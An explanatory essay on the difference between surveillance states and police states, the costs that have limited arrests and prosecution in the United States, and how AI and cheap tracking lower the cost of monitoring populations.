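# Surveillance states and police states: what has limited mass monitoring, and what AI changes

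## What separates a surveillance state from a police state

A surveillance state routinely collects and analyzes information about most of its population, whatever it then does with that information. In a police state, the police and security services coerce people with little legal or political restraint. A government may do either extensively without doing much of the other, but many people use the terms interchangeably because the best-known dictatorships of the twentieth century did both.

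Britain is the usual example of heavy watching with restrained policing. A House of Lords committee wrote in the late 2000s that successive governments had built "one of the most extensive and technologically advanced surveillance systems in the world". According to Privacy International's *Defining the surveillance state*, the national DNA database had by then captured 75% of the country's young black men. Yet the leader of the opposition, David Cameron, could attack the government for running a "surveillance state", win office, and see identity cards and a children's database scrapped. (The signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, went on collecting communications in bulk and in secret.)

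Xinjiang, in western China, combines heavy surveillance with harsh policing. In 2018 the economist Pierre Lemieux, drawing on reporting by *The Economist*, described identity cards tied to large databases, constant video monitoring, house-to-house inspections and, in the town of Hotan, a police station for every 500 inhabitants. The authorities ranked Uighurs by "trustworthiness" and sent those they thought unreliable to reeducation camps.

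Examples of harsh policing with little information come from further back in history. Ivan IV of Russia persecuted his subjects through the oprichnina, a force and a territory he set up in 1565, without anything like modern files on ordinary Russians. In 1570 his men sacked Novgorod on suspicion of treason. A ruler who cannot tell who did what may punish everyone. Victorian England, which Lemieux cites as a society that needed less surveillance, is a fair example of neither a surveillance state nor a police state, though the same cannot be said of British rule in Ireland and the colonies.

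All four are matters of degree, and some writers would draw the line elsewhere. The economist Mark Harrison, in *Mass surveillance what do we have to fear*, used his research on the KGB in Soviet Lithuania to list three hallmarks of a police state: pervasive surveillance, deliberate limits on people's movements and contacts, and the use of surveillance to intimidate nonconformists. Writing soon after Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks about American and British spying, he found only the first in most Western societies. Epstein (2026), in *AI-Powered Surveillance Is Turning the United States into a Digital Police State*, wrote for the Massachusetts branch of the American Civil Liberties Union that monitoring and repression of immigrants, protesters and political opponents had made the country increasingly a "digital police state". That charge depends on the repression, since large databases alone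 would not establish it. Privacy International counts the avoidance of judicial scrutiny among the marks of a surveillance state. That definition already includes escaping legal checks, so it can't be used to ask whether surveillance leads to lawless policing.

### Where "police state" comes from

The term "police state" began as a way to classify states, not as an insult. Chapman (1968), in *The Police-State*, traced it to the German *Polizeistaat*, one of three categories used by German lawyers. Another was the *Rechtsstaat*, a state under law. Eighteenth-century Prussia created the *Polizeistaat*. The devastation of the Thirty Years War had persuaded Prussia's leaders that only a disciplined and self-sufficient state could survive, so they broke the feudal powers of the aristocracy and governed through an obedient civil service and a strong army.

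"Police" had a wider meaning then. Dubber and Valverde, in *Policing the Rechtsstaat*, quote the English jurist William Blackstone, for whom it meant "the due regulation and domestic order of the kingdom", including manners and industriousness. English speakers began to use "police state" widely only in the 1930s, to describe the new totalitarian governments, and the term has kept that association. Chapman (1970), in *The Totalitarian Police State*, writes that the police state reached its last phase in Germany when the police apparatus displaced even the Nazi party as keeper of the regime's ideology.

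### Balkin's National Surveillance State

Jack Balkin, a constitutional lawyer at Yale, describes the surveillance state in less sinister terms. In *The Constitution in the National Surveillance State*, Balkin (2008) argued that the United States had spent the last part of the twentieth century developing a new way of governing, by collecting, collating and analysing information about populations. Its purposes ranged from stopping terrorists to paying benefits, so it is closer to the old Prussian idea of orderly administration than to the Gestapo.

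Balkin saw the surveillance state as the successor of two earlier forms of government. The welfare state had to identify people to pay them, which is why the Social Security number came to have so many uses. The national security state of the Cold War paid for much of the computing and interception technology. Both sources of demand were lasting, so he thought some kind of surveillance state was inevitable and asked only which kind Americans would get.

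Balkin also thought that the main technique of control had changed. Older theories of surveillance, above all Michel Foucault's, held that people become docile when they might be watched at any moment. Balkin argued that governments now gain more by connecting records, many of them records of innocent behavior, and that they can use data about some people to draw inferences about others whom nobody has watched. Cheap storage also brings what he called the death of amnesia. Protesters in public used to be safe mainly because most onlookers did not know who they were and would soon forget them. Cameras, face recognition and location tracking now preserve the scene and let officials match it with other times and places.

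He then distinguished authoritarian from democratic information states. He called authoritarian ones "gluttons" and "misers". They collect as much information as they can, which leaves them little reason to discard any of it, and disclose as little as possible about what they hold or how they operate. He called democratic ones "gourmets" and "philanthropists". They collect only what efficient government and security require, stop when the need ends, and regularly discard what they hold. Where copies are too scattered to destroy, they strictly regulate how the information is used. They disclose their laws and decisions so that the public can hold officials to account, and they share useful knowledge such as medical research.

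A government could fail every part of that test without arresting anyone. The dangers that lead to a police state are the ones Balkin described. Officials who aim at prevention may build a parallel system of enforcement that bypasses the Bill of Rights, as he thought the Bush administration had done with military detention and warrantless eavesdropping. Ordinary policing may then come to resemble the parallel system, because a tool that finds terrorists will also find people with unpaid parking tickets. Private companies make both easier because the Constitution does not bind them and they can sell the government what they collect. The legal scholar Orin Kerr published a response to the essay.

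### From record to penalty

Going from surveillance to a penalty involves six steps: recording, identifying, interpreting, proving, deciding to act, and punishing. If a car passes a camera a block from a protest, for example, recording the car is only the first step.

Recording is now close to automatic. License plate readers are cameras that read passing plates and store them in a searchable database. One American vendor, Flock Safety, operates about 120,000 of them, which make about 20 billion scans a month, or roughly 5,500 per camera per day, according to figures in Reason Foundation's *Automated license plate readers require scrutiny—and due process*. Drivers cannot opt out because the law requires them to display a plate, as Coin Center's *Flock is different* points out. Bondank (2026) warned in *The Law Can't Keep Up with Flock's AI Surveillance* that a system sold for reading plates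 can now track dissenters.

Identifying means attaching the record to a person. The plate leads to the car's registered owner, who may not have been driving, and the software may have confused a zero with the letter O, a common error according to the Cato Institute (2026). Other data can help identify the person. Ball (2026), in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, imagines federal agencies using legally purchased commercial data to identify the people behind anonymous accounts that post about a protest. An account once used to log in to a delivery service, for example, is already linked to a real name.

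Then a person or program has to interpret the record. The owner of a car recorded near a march may have taken part or may just live nearby. In April 2025, sheriff's deputies in Brown County, Wisconsin, used Flock's network to follow the movements of Edward Abrams-Phillips, a driver who had an outstanding warrant. The record showed repeated trips to Michigan, where marijuana is legal. The deputies took the trips as a sign of drugs and cited them, along with a claimed smell of marijuana, to justify searching his car. Reason Foundation accepts that the stop was reasonable but objects to the use of lawful travel as evidence.

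Proving guilt requires evidence that an offense took place and that the accused committed it. Attending a protest is lawful in the United States, so a prosecutor would need evidence of a crime, such as a smashed window, and of the driver's connection to it. Officials sometimes skip this step. In September 2025 a camera in Bow Mar, Colorado, correctly recorded a truck matching Chrisanna Elser's at about the time someone stole a neighbor's package. An officer issued Elser a summons on that basis alone and declined to look at the dashcam and doorbell footage she offered. The department dropped the case after she spent two weeks assembling evidence of her innocence.

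Before acting, an officer or prosecutor has to decide that a case deserves time that could go to another. Punishment may be a fine or prison sentence after a trial, but the government may also punish someone without going to court, for example by barring them from boarding a plane.

A surveillance state records, identifies and interprets. A police state is distinguished by how it handles proof, the decision to act, and punishment. In Xinjiang the authorities could move directly from interpretation to punishment by sending people to camps based on their trustworthiness ranking.

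Because the steps run in series, the number of penalties each month cannot exceed the capacity of the most limited step. In a hypothetical system, cameras record a million plates a month, staff can check 2,000, and prosecutors can bring 50 cases. Ten times as many cameras would still yield at most 50 prosecutions. Software that checked all million plates would not raise that limit either, but it would let officials choose their 50 cases from a far larger pool. That makes it easier to enforce a widely broken law only against chosen people, a practice called selective enforcement.

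Costs follow a similar pattern. If a scan costs a cent, a check $20 and a prosecution $5,000, making scans free saves only one cent per case, so a state can save far more by making prosecutions cheaper.

The need for human review has limited mass surveillance. Giving each of Flock's 20 billion monthly scans one second of human attention would take about 35,000 full-time workers, so without software nearly all of the scans would go unseen. Communist governments handled the same shortage by limiting movement and contact, Harrison's second hallmark, which reduced what their agencies had to watch to an amount they could handle. North Korea still keeps foreign travel to a bare minimum.

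The limit holds only while every case must go through every step. A government can remove a bottleneck without hiring anyone if it stops requiring proof or penalizes people automatically after an alert.

### The American legal terms

American law limits these steps mostly through the Fourth Amendment to the Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. The government conducts a *search* when it seeks information by physically intruding on a person's property or by intruding on privacy the person can reasonably expect. A *warrant* is a judge's written permission to search or to arrest. An arrest or a search warrant requires *probable cause*, meaning facts that would lead a reasonable person to believe that someone has committed a crime or that the search will turn up evidence of one. Under the *third-party doctrine*, people generally lose constitutional privacy protection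 for records they share with a company. The Supreme Court applied this rule to bank records in 1976 and to dialed telephone numbers in 1979, and has since narrowed it for some location data.

These rules restrict the later steps much more than the early ones. Balkin noted that governments could put cameras in streets and parks without a warrant, because courts recognized no expectation of privacy there. He also noted that the Fourth Amendment places few limits on how the government analyzes data it already holds, and does not require it to delete any. On that reading, officials could photograph the car near the protest, trace its owner and study its movements without having to show a judge anything, but they would need probable cause to make an arrest.

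### Three views of what AI changes

People who agree on all of this still disagree about what follows when AI makes the early steps cheap. Some think the expense of surveillance itself protected people. Lemieux argued that surveillance, once in place, makes further control cheaper and so more tempting, and *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) attributes a dramatic fall in the cost and labor of mass surveillance to AI. Others reply that a government that knows more must still arrest, charge and convict people, and that the restraints that matter are the ones on those acts. Charles Fain Lehman of the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, defended license plate readers in *The Atlantic* in August 2026. According to the Cato Institute, he argued that offenders who expect to be caught commit fewer crimes, so surer detection could leave fewer people in the criminal justice system.

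## What an arrest and a prosecution cost, and why most offenses go unpunished

If arrests and prosecutions are expensive, a state that learns of many more offenses may still punish few of them. Even a minor case is expensive. Suppose a man leaves a pharmacy with $40 of razor blades in his coat, and a guard stops him at the door and calls the police.

### From arrest to sentence

Two officers drive to the store, question the guard, watch the video and search the man. If they arrest him, they take him to the station, where staff photograph and fingerprint him and list his belongings. The officers store the razor blades as evidence and write a report, and they answer no other calls until they finish.

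Hunt, Saunders and Kilmer (2018), in *Estimates of Law Enforcement Costs by Crime Type for Benefit-Cost Analyses*, combined police budgets with studies of how officers spend their time to estimate what police spend responding to a reported crime. The average was $1,300 for a property crime, with a likely range of $700 to $1,700, and $10,900 for a violent crime. Most reports lead to no arrest. In 2025 there were about six reported property crimes for every property arrest, according to the FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026). At that rate, police spend about $7,900 responding to property crimes for each property arrest they make.

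The man may then wait in jail to see a judge. A consulting firm asked every jail in Washington State for its costs and calculated an average of $196.30 per person per day, according to the Washington Department of Corrections (2025). At that rate, two days in jail would cost about $390.

Next a prosecutor reads the report and decides whether to charge him. The prosecutor may drop the case because the video is unclear, the store will not send a witness, or other cases matter more. If the case goes ahead and the man cannot afford a lawyer, the government must offer him one before a judge can send him to jail. The National Public Defense Workload Study, which RAND published in 2023, recommended 13.8 hours of a defender's time for a low-level misdemeanor. A 1973 standard allowed one lawyer 400 misdemeanors a year, or about five hours each.

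Judicial and legal services cost taxpayers roughly $300 to $600 per reported larceny, in 2010 dollars. Police make about one arrest for every six reported thefts, so the cost per arrest is $1,800 to $3,600. The figure would be far higher if many defendants went to trial, which can occupy a judge, two lawyers, several witnesses and a jury for a day or more. A guilty plea to a misdemeanor may take minutes. In 2012 the Supreme Court said that 94% of state convictions came from guilty pleas.

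Together these figures total between $10,000 and $12,000 for a theft of $40, mostly for police work. That is too high for a typical shoplifting case, because the total mixes prices from different years, averages in burglaries and car thefts, and includes in the cost of each arrest the cost of other crimes that police never solved.

It also leaves out what the public might think an arrest is worth. In surveys, people say they would pay close to $100,000 to avoid an aggravated assault, according to Wheeler (2026), in *Notes on Valuing the Cost of Crime*, while police labor for an assault costs closer to $10,000. Wheeler prefers the smaller number because a police chief can check the labor hours behind it. It is also the one that affects how many arrests a department can afford.

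### What one more arrest adds

Average cost is a poor guide to the cost of one more arrest. Economists call the change in total spending from handling one more case the *marginal cost*, and a guide from the Vera Institute of Justice (2013), a criminal justice research group, explains how to calculate it for arrests and court cases. In Washington State in 2009, a jail place cost an average of $28,900 a year, but an additional prisoner added only $3,457 in the short run, according to a Vera factsheet (2013). The new prisoner needs meals and clean sheets, but the building and the guards are already there. If the number of prisoners rises enough that the jail must hire more guards or open another wing, the added cost per prisoner rises to $21,469 a year.

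Cost is a weak protection against a small number of arrests. A government could easily afford to jail 50 journalists, but to jail 50,000 protesters it would need more buildings, guards and court dates than it had.

Mueller-Smith argues in *Should Arrest and Incarceration Costs be Included* that the cost of a new policing policy should include everything that happens to people who would not otherwise have entered the system, because charging, jail, probation and parole each use up finite public resources. A camera that leads to 1,000 additional arrests therefore costs the public much more than the price of the camera.

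### How many offenses lead to an arrest or a charge

American police made about 7.5 million arrests in 2024, according to the Council on Criminal Justice's *Who Gets Arrested in America* (2025). That was a quarter fewer than in 2019 and half the 1997 peak of about 15 million. Crime declined over that period, and many states stopped treating marijuana possession as a crime. Adult drug arrests fell by 47% between 2019 and 2024. A shortage of officers cannot explain the overall fall in arrests, because the country did not lose half its police after 1997.

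Most arrests are for fairly minor offenses. In the FBI tables that OpenCrime's *US Arrest Statistics 2024* reproduces, serious violent crime accounted for 5.6% of arrests and property crime for 12.1%. Police made 804,926 arrests for driving under the influence and 271,642 for disorderly conduct. The largest category, with 2.5 million arrests, was "all other offenses", which covers violations of state and local law that the tables don't list separately. Many of these arrests involved no handcuffs, because the FBI also counts a citation or a summons as an arrest, as Beard Bros Pharms' *A Look at Cannabis Enforcement in the US* points out. Either one costs much less than taking someone to jail.

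The FBI publishes a clearance rate for serious crimes, which is the share of reported crimes that police count as solved. Police usually clear a crime by arresting someone. They can also clear it when they have identified the offender but cannot make an arrest, for example because the offender has died or the victim will not cooperate. In 2025 police cleared 47.4% of reported violent crimes and 17.4% of reported property crimes. The clearance rate for violent crimes was 43.8% in 2024, according to the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump.

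Victims reported only 41.5% of violent crimes and 31.8% of property crimes in 2022, according to federal Bureau of Justice Statistics figures cited in Gardner Magazine's *U.S. Crime Trends*. Multiplying those rates by the 2025 clearance rates suggests that police solve about 20% of violent crimes and between 5% and 6% of property crimes. These are rough estimates, because the two sets of figures come from different years and use different definitions of violent crime. Offenses without a victim, such as possessing drugs or drinking in a park, have no clearance rate because nobody knows how many take place.

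After an arrest, the prosecutor may decline the case. There is no national count of how often state prosecutors do so, and local practice varies widely. In Washington, D.C., the U.S. Attorney prosecutes most adult crime, local as well as federal. *The Washington Post* reported that in the 2022 fiscal year the office declined to prosecute about two thirds of the people police arrested. The U.S. Attorney partly blamed the city's crime laboratory, which had lost its accreditation. In August 2025, Trump sent a federal task force to the city. The America First Policy Institute counted 16,724 cases charged by the office over the next year, 67% more than in the year before.

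Staffing usually changes much more slowly. The number of full-time criminal justice workers in California rose by 1.0% from 2024 to 2025, according to the state Department of Justice's *Crime in California 2025* (2026). The Washington figures suggest that a determined government does not have to wait for that kind of growth.

### A city where everyone breaks the law

Suppose a city has one million adults, and each commits one minor offense a month for which police could make an arrest. That makes 12 million offenses a year. The city has 2,000 officers who each work 1,600 hours a year, and an arrest takes eight officer-hours. If the officers did nothing else, they could make 400,000 arrests a year, about 3% of the offenses. To make an arrest for every offense, the city would need 60,000 officers, or 6% of its adults.

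Real officers make far fewer arrests than the 200 a year in the hypothetical city. The FBI recorded 89,180 assaulted officers in 2024, or 13.6 per 100, which implies about 656,000 officers in the agencies that reported. Dividing the year's 7.5 million arrests among them gives about 11 per officer. The true average is probably a little lower, since some agencies did not report. Officers also patrol, answer calls, direct traffic and investigate, and some hold desk jobs.

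| Assumption | Arrests a year by 2,000 officers | Share of 12 million offenses |
|---|---|---|
| Eight hours per arrest, no other duties | 400,000 | 3.3% |
| Five hours per arrest, no other duties | 640,000 | 5.3% |
| Actual US average, about 11.4 arrests per officer | 23,000 | 0.2% |

The middle row shows what would happen if paperwork took three of the eight hours and software, perhaps an AI report writer, did all of it. Arrests would rise by 60%, but nearly 95% of offenses would still go unpunished.

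The assumption of one offense a month is harder to replace with a real figure, but surveys cover a few common offenses. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that American adults drove after drinking too much about 127 million times in 2020. Comparing that with the number of arrests for drunk and drugged driving in 2024 gives roughly one arrest for every 160 trips. Police look for drunk drivers, and most voters want them punished, so the odds of arrest for something like littering must be lower.

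The courts would run out of capacity before the police did. If all 400,000 people arrested were charged and each had a public defender for the recommended 13.8 hours, the city would need about 3,450 defenders, each working the same hours as one of its 2,000 officers. Jailing each arrested person for one day would fill about 1,100 beds every night and cost $79 million a year at Washington State's average rate. The city could manage with fewer defenders if most defendants pleaded guilty at their first or second hearing, as many do now.

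### Costs that no budget shows

An arrest also uses up cooperation and goodwill. These losses are hard to put a price on, but they can stop a case that the government could easily afford.

The first difficulty is often getting witnesses to testify. The pharmacy's guard may have moved to another job by the trial date, and the store may not want to pay someone to sit in a courthouse for a $40 theft. An assault victim may be afraid of the accused or married to him. The same reluctance partly explains the low reporting rates.

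Jurors can refuse too. In 2010 a court in Missoula, Montana, had trouble seating a jury for a marijuana case because several prospective jurors said they would not convict anyone over such a small amount. During the federal operation in Washington, D.C., in August 2025, Sean Dunn threw a sandwich at a federal officer. A grand jury refused to indict him for a felony. Prosecutors then charged him with a misdemeanor, and in November a trial jury acquitted him. The government had spent months on the case, and its defeat drew national attention.

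Officers have their own reasons not to enforce the law. An arrest near the end of a shift can mean hours of paperwork, and one that goes wrong can lead to a complaint, a lawsuit or a video on the evening news. For several weeks in the winter of 2014–15, New York City officers who were angry with their mayor almost stopped writing tickets for minor offenses, although the laws and the budget had not changed.

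Politicians can lose voters' support over how they enforce the law. After decades of marijuana arrests, voters in Colorado and Washington State legalized the drug in 2012, and many other states followed. Ten states, led by Texas, made about 60% of the country's marijuana arrests in 2025, according to NORML's *60 Percent of All Marijuana Arrests Nationwide Occurred in These Ten States* (2026), an analysis of FBI data by a group that campaigns for legalization. None of the ten allowed recreational use that year. But voters can also demand more punishment. In 2022 San Francisco's voters removed their district attorney, Chesa Boudin, whom critics considered too lenient.

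Public resistance therefore protects people unequally. Arresting a popular shopkeeper for a trivial offense may lead to protests and a jury unwilling to convict, while arresting a homeless man for the same offense may draw no reaction. A government that wants to punish an unpopular group can expect less resistance from witnesses, jurors and voters, so the group has less protection when it most needs it.

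### What the accused pays

Many of the burdens of an arrest fall on the person arrested, and they do little to restrain the officials who impose them. The political scientist Malcolm Feeley described these burdens in *The Process Is the Punishment* (1979), a study of a lower criminal court in New Haven, Connecticut. In a sample of 1,640 cases, he found no jury trials, and only about one defendant in twenty received a jail sentence. More defendants spent time in jail while their cases were pending than were sentenced to jail.

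Feeley argued that for most of these defendants the real penalty was the process itself. They lost wages each time they came to court, paid a bail bondsman or a lawyer, and worried for weeks about the outcome. The fine was often smaller than what they had already lost. Many gave up their rights because using them would have cost more than a conviction. A defendant who misses three days of work to avoid a $50 fine ends up worse off than one who pleads guilty on the first morning.

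Prosecutors' shortage of time protects people from conviction but gives them little protection from arrest, so police can punish someone with an arrest that never leads to a conviction. Chrisanna Elser, the driver in the Colorado package case, lost two weeks to proving her innocence.

Some governments also make the accused pay fees. The Vera Institute of Justice's *The High Price of Using Justice Fines and Fees* lists fees in Washington State that include $250 for access to a diversion program, which lets a defendant avoid prosecution, $150 for supervision before trial and $100 a month for probation. Courts may also charge people $100 for preparing their arrest warrant and up to $100 for each day in jail. The maximum jail fee, if paid in full, would cover about half of the state's average daily jail cost.

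Fees like these could loosen the practical limit on punishment by covering its cost, but many of the people who owe them have little money, and collection is expensive. The Washington State Budget and Policy Center estimated that administering this debt costs the state's superior courts $2 million a year. The state grant that helps local courts with collection was $441,000 in 2025.

### Why so many people are open to arrest

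Police need to identify a law that someone has broken before they can make an arrest, and American law makes this requirement easy to meet. In 2001 the Supreme Court upheld the arrest of a Texas driver whom an officer had handcuffed and jailed for a seat-belt violation punishable only by a fine. So an officer who has seen a minor offense may have grounds for an arrest, even if the offense isn't the real reason for it.

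The legal scholar William Stuntz explained how the law became so broad in *The Pathological Politics of Criminal Law* (2001). Legislators win votes by creating crimes but seldom by repealing them. They can also write laws more broadly than they want them applied, because they expect prosecutors to ignore the trivial cases. Prosecutors benefit because, where several crimes overlap, they can charge whichever is easiest to prove, or threaten to charge them all and drop some in return for a guilty plea. For example, it is hard to prove that a man meant to sell drugs. If the legislature makes it a serious crime to possess more than a certain weight, the prosecutor only has to prove that he had the drugs and how much they weighed. Broad laws thus make guilt easier to prove and trials rarer, and they let officials decide which of the many offenders go to prison.

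TechRadar's *AI and the Future of Law Enforcement*, an opinion article by the chief executive of FairPlay, puts more weight on the limits of enforcement. There have never been enough police officers, tax auditors or building inspectors to catch every violation, so lawmakers have written rules assuming that most violations would go unpunished. Both accounts are plausible, and they reinforce each other, since a legislator who expects light enforcement has less reason to write laws carefully.

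A well-known example is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, which forbids people to exceed their authorized access to a computer. The government long interpreted this to include using a work computer for a forbidden purpose. The Supreme Court rejected that interpretation in 2021, partly because it would have made criminals of millions of ordinary users. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) uses the act as a case study in discussing biased enforcement, and argues that general, long-established rules are safer than new ones written for each technology.

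The breadth of criminal codes determines who police can arrest, but not how many arrests they make. Arrests fell by half between 1997 and 2024, although the codes did not shrink.

Cities and counties add their own laws, and until recently nobody could study these nationally because thousands of local governments publish their codes separately. In *Freeing the Law with LOCUS*, Peskoff, Barrow and colleagues (2026) collected the codes of 9,239 cities and counties, about seven million pages. Their public version has 2.2 million passages and covers 2,309 of the country's 3,144 counties. For each county covered, it includes the county's own code or its largest city's, whichever is longer.

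They scored each passage for *enforcement discretion*, which they define as the degree to which a person's exposure to enforcement depends on an official's choice instead of the person's own conduct. To score high, a law must expose many people, because its terms are vague or the conduct is common, and must also leave officials free to decide whether, when and against whom to act. An ordinance against "annoying" behavior in a park that let officers decide whom to cite would score high. A parking rule that applied to every driver but required a ticket for every violation would score low. So would a rule that let a mayor choose any office furniture, since it exposes no private person to enforcement.

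To produce the scores, the researchers had a language model, GPT-5.4-nano, compare 10,000 ordinances in pairs, 200,000 times. For each pair, the model chose the ordinance that left more to official discretion, or declared a tie, then judged the pair again in reverse order to reduce any bias toward the one it read first. The researchers converted the results into a single scale using a rating system like those that rank video game players. They then trained a smaller model to predict an ordinance's place on the scale from its text, and used it to score the remaining ordinances. They did the same for three other qualities, including how hard a law is to understand and how far it protects people from themselves. On ordinances the smaller model had not seen, its predictions had correlations of 0.82 to 0.94 with the original ratings, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

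That correlation shows that one model can imitate another, but not that lawyers or police officers would rank the ordinances the same way. Peskoff and colleagues say that review by lawyers and judges would improve their labels. The scores also describe only the wording of a rule, not how often anyone enforces it. The researchers reported national results for the other qualities, finding that county codes are harder to understand than city codes on average and that Florida's are more than twice as opaque as any other state's. They gave no national figure for discretion, so we don't yet know from LOCUS how many Americans depend on an official's restraint, though it offers a way to measure this.

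They also found that city codes contain more rules about nuisance and public order than county codes, which deal more with zoning. People in cities therefore probably live under more rules that an officer or a camera can see them break in the street.

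## The view that cost protected people and AI is removing it

Justice Samuel Alito wrote in 2012 that before computers, the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". He was writing in *United States v. Jones*, in which the Supreme Court held that police had carried out a search by attaching a GPS tracker to a suspect's car and following it for 28 days. Without a tracker, Alito pointed out, police would have needed a large team of agents, several vehicles and perhaps aircraft. They would have spent that much only in an unusually important case, so ordinary drivers did not need a law to stop police from following them for a month.

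The legal scholar Harry Surden made the general argument in 2007 that the expense of invading people's privacy protects them much as a legal right would, and that they can lose this protection suddenly when a new technology makes the invasion cheap, even if no law changes. The law has long allowed a police officer to watch anyone in a public street, which was tolerable partly because an officer could watch only a few people at a time. When watching costs almost nothing, the same rule allows the police to watch everyone.

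### The price of following someone

*Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (Bankston and Soltani, 2014) supplied the figures that Alito had not given. Its title comes from Alito's joke that an eighteenth-century government could have matched the GPS tracker only by hiding a very small and patient constable in the suspect's coach. Soltani writes in *The Cost of Surveillance* that the idea for the paper came from a congressional hearing where Representative Trey Gowdy asked how tracking someone by GPS differed from following them down the street.

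Their estimates are based on the hourly cost of an FBI agent. An agent's salary, benefits and extra pay for long hours came to about $131,000 a year, or $50 an hour. A single agent on foot is likely to lose the suspect or attract notice, so covert teams use a "surveillance box" of about five people, placed so that one can follow whichever way the suspect turns. Five agents cost $250 an hour on foot, or $275 if each has a car, at $5 an hour per car.

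A radio beeper, the tracking device of the 1980s, reduces the team to two agents in one car, but they still have to stay within a few miles of the suspect. With a GPS tracker, nobody has to follow the suspect. Two agents spend an hour attaching it and another removing it, and the service costs $40 a month, so the total is $240 whether the tracking lasts a day or four weeks. Phone companies made tracking even cheaper, with Sprint charging police $30 a month in 2009 to locate a customer's phone.

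The table gives the total cost of each method, with the cost per hour in brackets.

| Method | One day | One week | 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent on foot | $1,200 ($50.00) | $8,400 ($50.00) | $33,600 ($50.00) |
| Two agents in one car | $2,520 ($105.00) | $17,640 ($105.00) | $70,560 ($105.00) |
| Covert team of five on foot | $6,000 ($250.00) | $42,000 ($250.00) | $168,000 ($250.00) |
| Covert team in five cars | $6,600 ($275.00) | $46,200 ($275.00) | $184,800 ($275.00) |
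| Radio beeper and one car | $2,720 ($113.33) | $17,840 ($106.19) | $70,760 ($105.30) |
| "Stingray" (imitation cell tower) and one car | $2,520 ($105.00) | $17,640 ($105.00) | $70,560 ($105.00) |
| GPS tracker | $240 ($10.00) | $240 ($1.43) | $240 ($0.36) |
| Phone location from AT&T | $125 ($5.21) | $275 ($1.64) | $800 ($1.19) |
| Phone location from T-Mobile | $100 ($4.17) | $700 ($4.17) | $2,800 ($4.17) |
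| Phone location from Sprint | $30 ($1.25) | $30 ($0.18) | $30 ($0.04) |

Following someone for four weeks with a covert team in five cars costs 770 times as much as using a GPS tracker and about 6,000 times as much as using Sprint's service. These rough estimates exclude equipment. The main equipment for phone tracking is the cell network, which phone companies had already built for their customers, so the police paid almost nothing toward it.

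After the *Jones* decision, the FBI had to switch off about 3,000 GPS trackers or get warrants for them. The FBI employed 13,785 agents. To follow 3,000 people with teams of five, it would have needed 15,000 agents on duty at all times, or about 50,000 in total if each worked 50 hours a week.

### The tenfold test

Bankston and Soltani proposed that courts use these prices to decide when the Fourth Amendment applies. Under their rule, using a new technique violates a reasonable expectation of privacy if it costs at most a tenth as much as the old one. They drew on the legal scholar Orin Kerr's theory that courts tighten the rules when technology strengthens the police and relax them when it helps criminals.

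Their test fits the Supreme Court's decisions on tracking cars. In the 1980s the Court let police follow a beeper on public roads without a warrant. Over four weeks, covert pursuit costs only 2.6 times as much without a beeper as with one, while a GPS tracker costs about one three-hundredth as much as a beeper. The tracker becomes ten times cheaper than the beeper only after about 21 hours, which roughly matches Alito's opinion accepting short periods of tracking on public streets and objecting to long ones.

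The test is weak as a legal rule because its result depends on which older technique a court chooses for comparison. Suppose the cost of tracking falls to a quarter of its previous level three times in a row. No single step would fail the test, though tracking would end up 64 times cheaper. Bankston and Soltani admit that the figure of ten is somewhat arbitrary. Their broader claim, that a large enough fall in cost changes the relationship between police and public, doesn't depend on the exact figure.

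They also priced only the collection of the data, not the work of studying it. This makes little difference for a five-car team, because the agents learn where the suspect goes as they drive, but it matters for a month of phone locations. If an agent spent an hour a week going through Sprint's $30 record, the review would cost $200, nearly seven times as much as the data.

### Why nobody could read it all

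By the 2010s, intelligence agencies were collecting far more than their staff could examine. In a secret 2010 report, later obtained by The Intercept (2016), British officials warned that the domestic security service MI5 could collect "significantly more than it is able to exploit fully". They feared that it would miss life-saving intelligence it already held. The Intercept (2015) described about a dozen leaked documents in which specialists at the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, worried that a policy of collecting everything was making terrorists harder to find.

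Satellite images caused the same problem. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency analyzes them for the US government. Its director at the time, Robert Cardillo, said in a speech printed by Breaking Defense (2017) that the agency would need eight million analysts to examine by hand the commercial imagery it expected over the next 20 years. Federal News Network reported a figure of six million from another conference. Early in Cardillo's career, images that no one looked at went into the library.

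Some of these officials had reasons to stress the problem. The British report was a briefing for the Cabinet Office and the Treasury, and Cardillo was arguing for new ways of working. But the NSA specialists are harder to dismiss, because they were complaining to colleagues about their own agency's policy.

In *AI and Mass Spying* (2023), the security writer Bruce Schneier distinguishes surveillance, in a narrow sense, from spying. A private detective hired to put someone under surveillance reports where the person went, whom they met and what they bought, while one hired to spy on them bugs the house and reports what they said. Phones, bank cards and apps made surveillance of whole populations cheap, because a computer can easily sort places, times and amounts. Spying remained expensive because someone had to listen to the conversations and make sense of them. Censors in China could search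 for forbidden words, but that was crude and people easily got around it.

Schneier argued that language models would remove this limit because they are good at summarizing. Officials could ask a model who had discussed a certain subject in the past month, or who was planning to attend a protest. They could also map an organization by finding someone who gives similar instructions to several people, then tracing whom those people instruct. He admitted that the models missed important things and made mistakes, but so do human listeners, and a government can run millions of copies of a model.

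If a government recorded an hour of conversation a day from each of a million people, listening to all of it would take 365 million hours a year, or about 228,000 full-time workers. At $50 an hour, they would cost $18 billion. AI companies price text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and an hour of talk comes to roughly 12,000 of them. At $0.10 per million tokens, a model could read a year of transcripts for about $440,000. Producing the transcripts would cost more than that. If transcription cost five cents per hour of speech, the total would be about $19 million, or a thousandth of the cost of the human listeners.

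The shortage of analysts gave the most protection to people whom no official had a reason to look up, which is nearly everybody, so they have the most to lose if reading records becomes cheap. It gave less protection to people already under suspicion. An agency could assign its few analysts to them and go back through old records that nobody had yet read, which Schneier calls surveillance backward in time.

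### Putting scattered records together

A model can also combine records that reveal little separately. Suppose a man's phone is at a church hall every Tuesday evening, his card records show a taxi home from a bar in March and no drinks after that, and a license plate reader records his car outside a clinic. An investigator with all three records might guess that he is recovering from alcoholism. Before AI, few agencies would have spent an afternoon working this out about someone they didn't suspect of anything.

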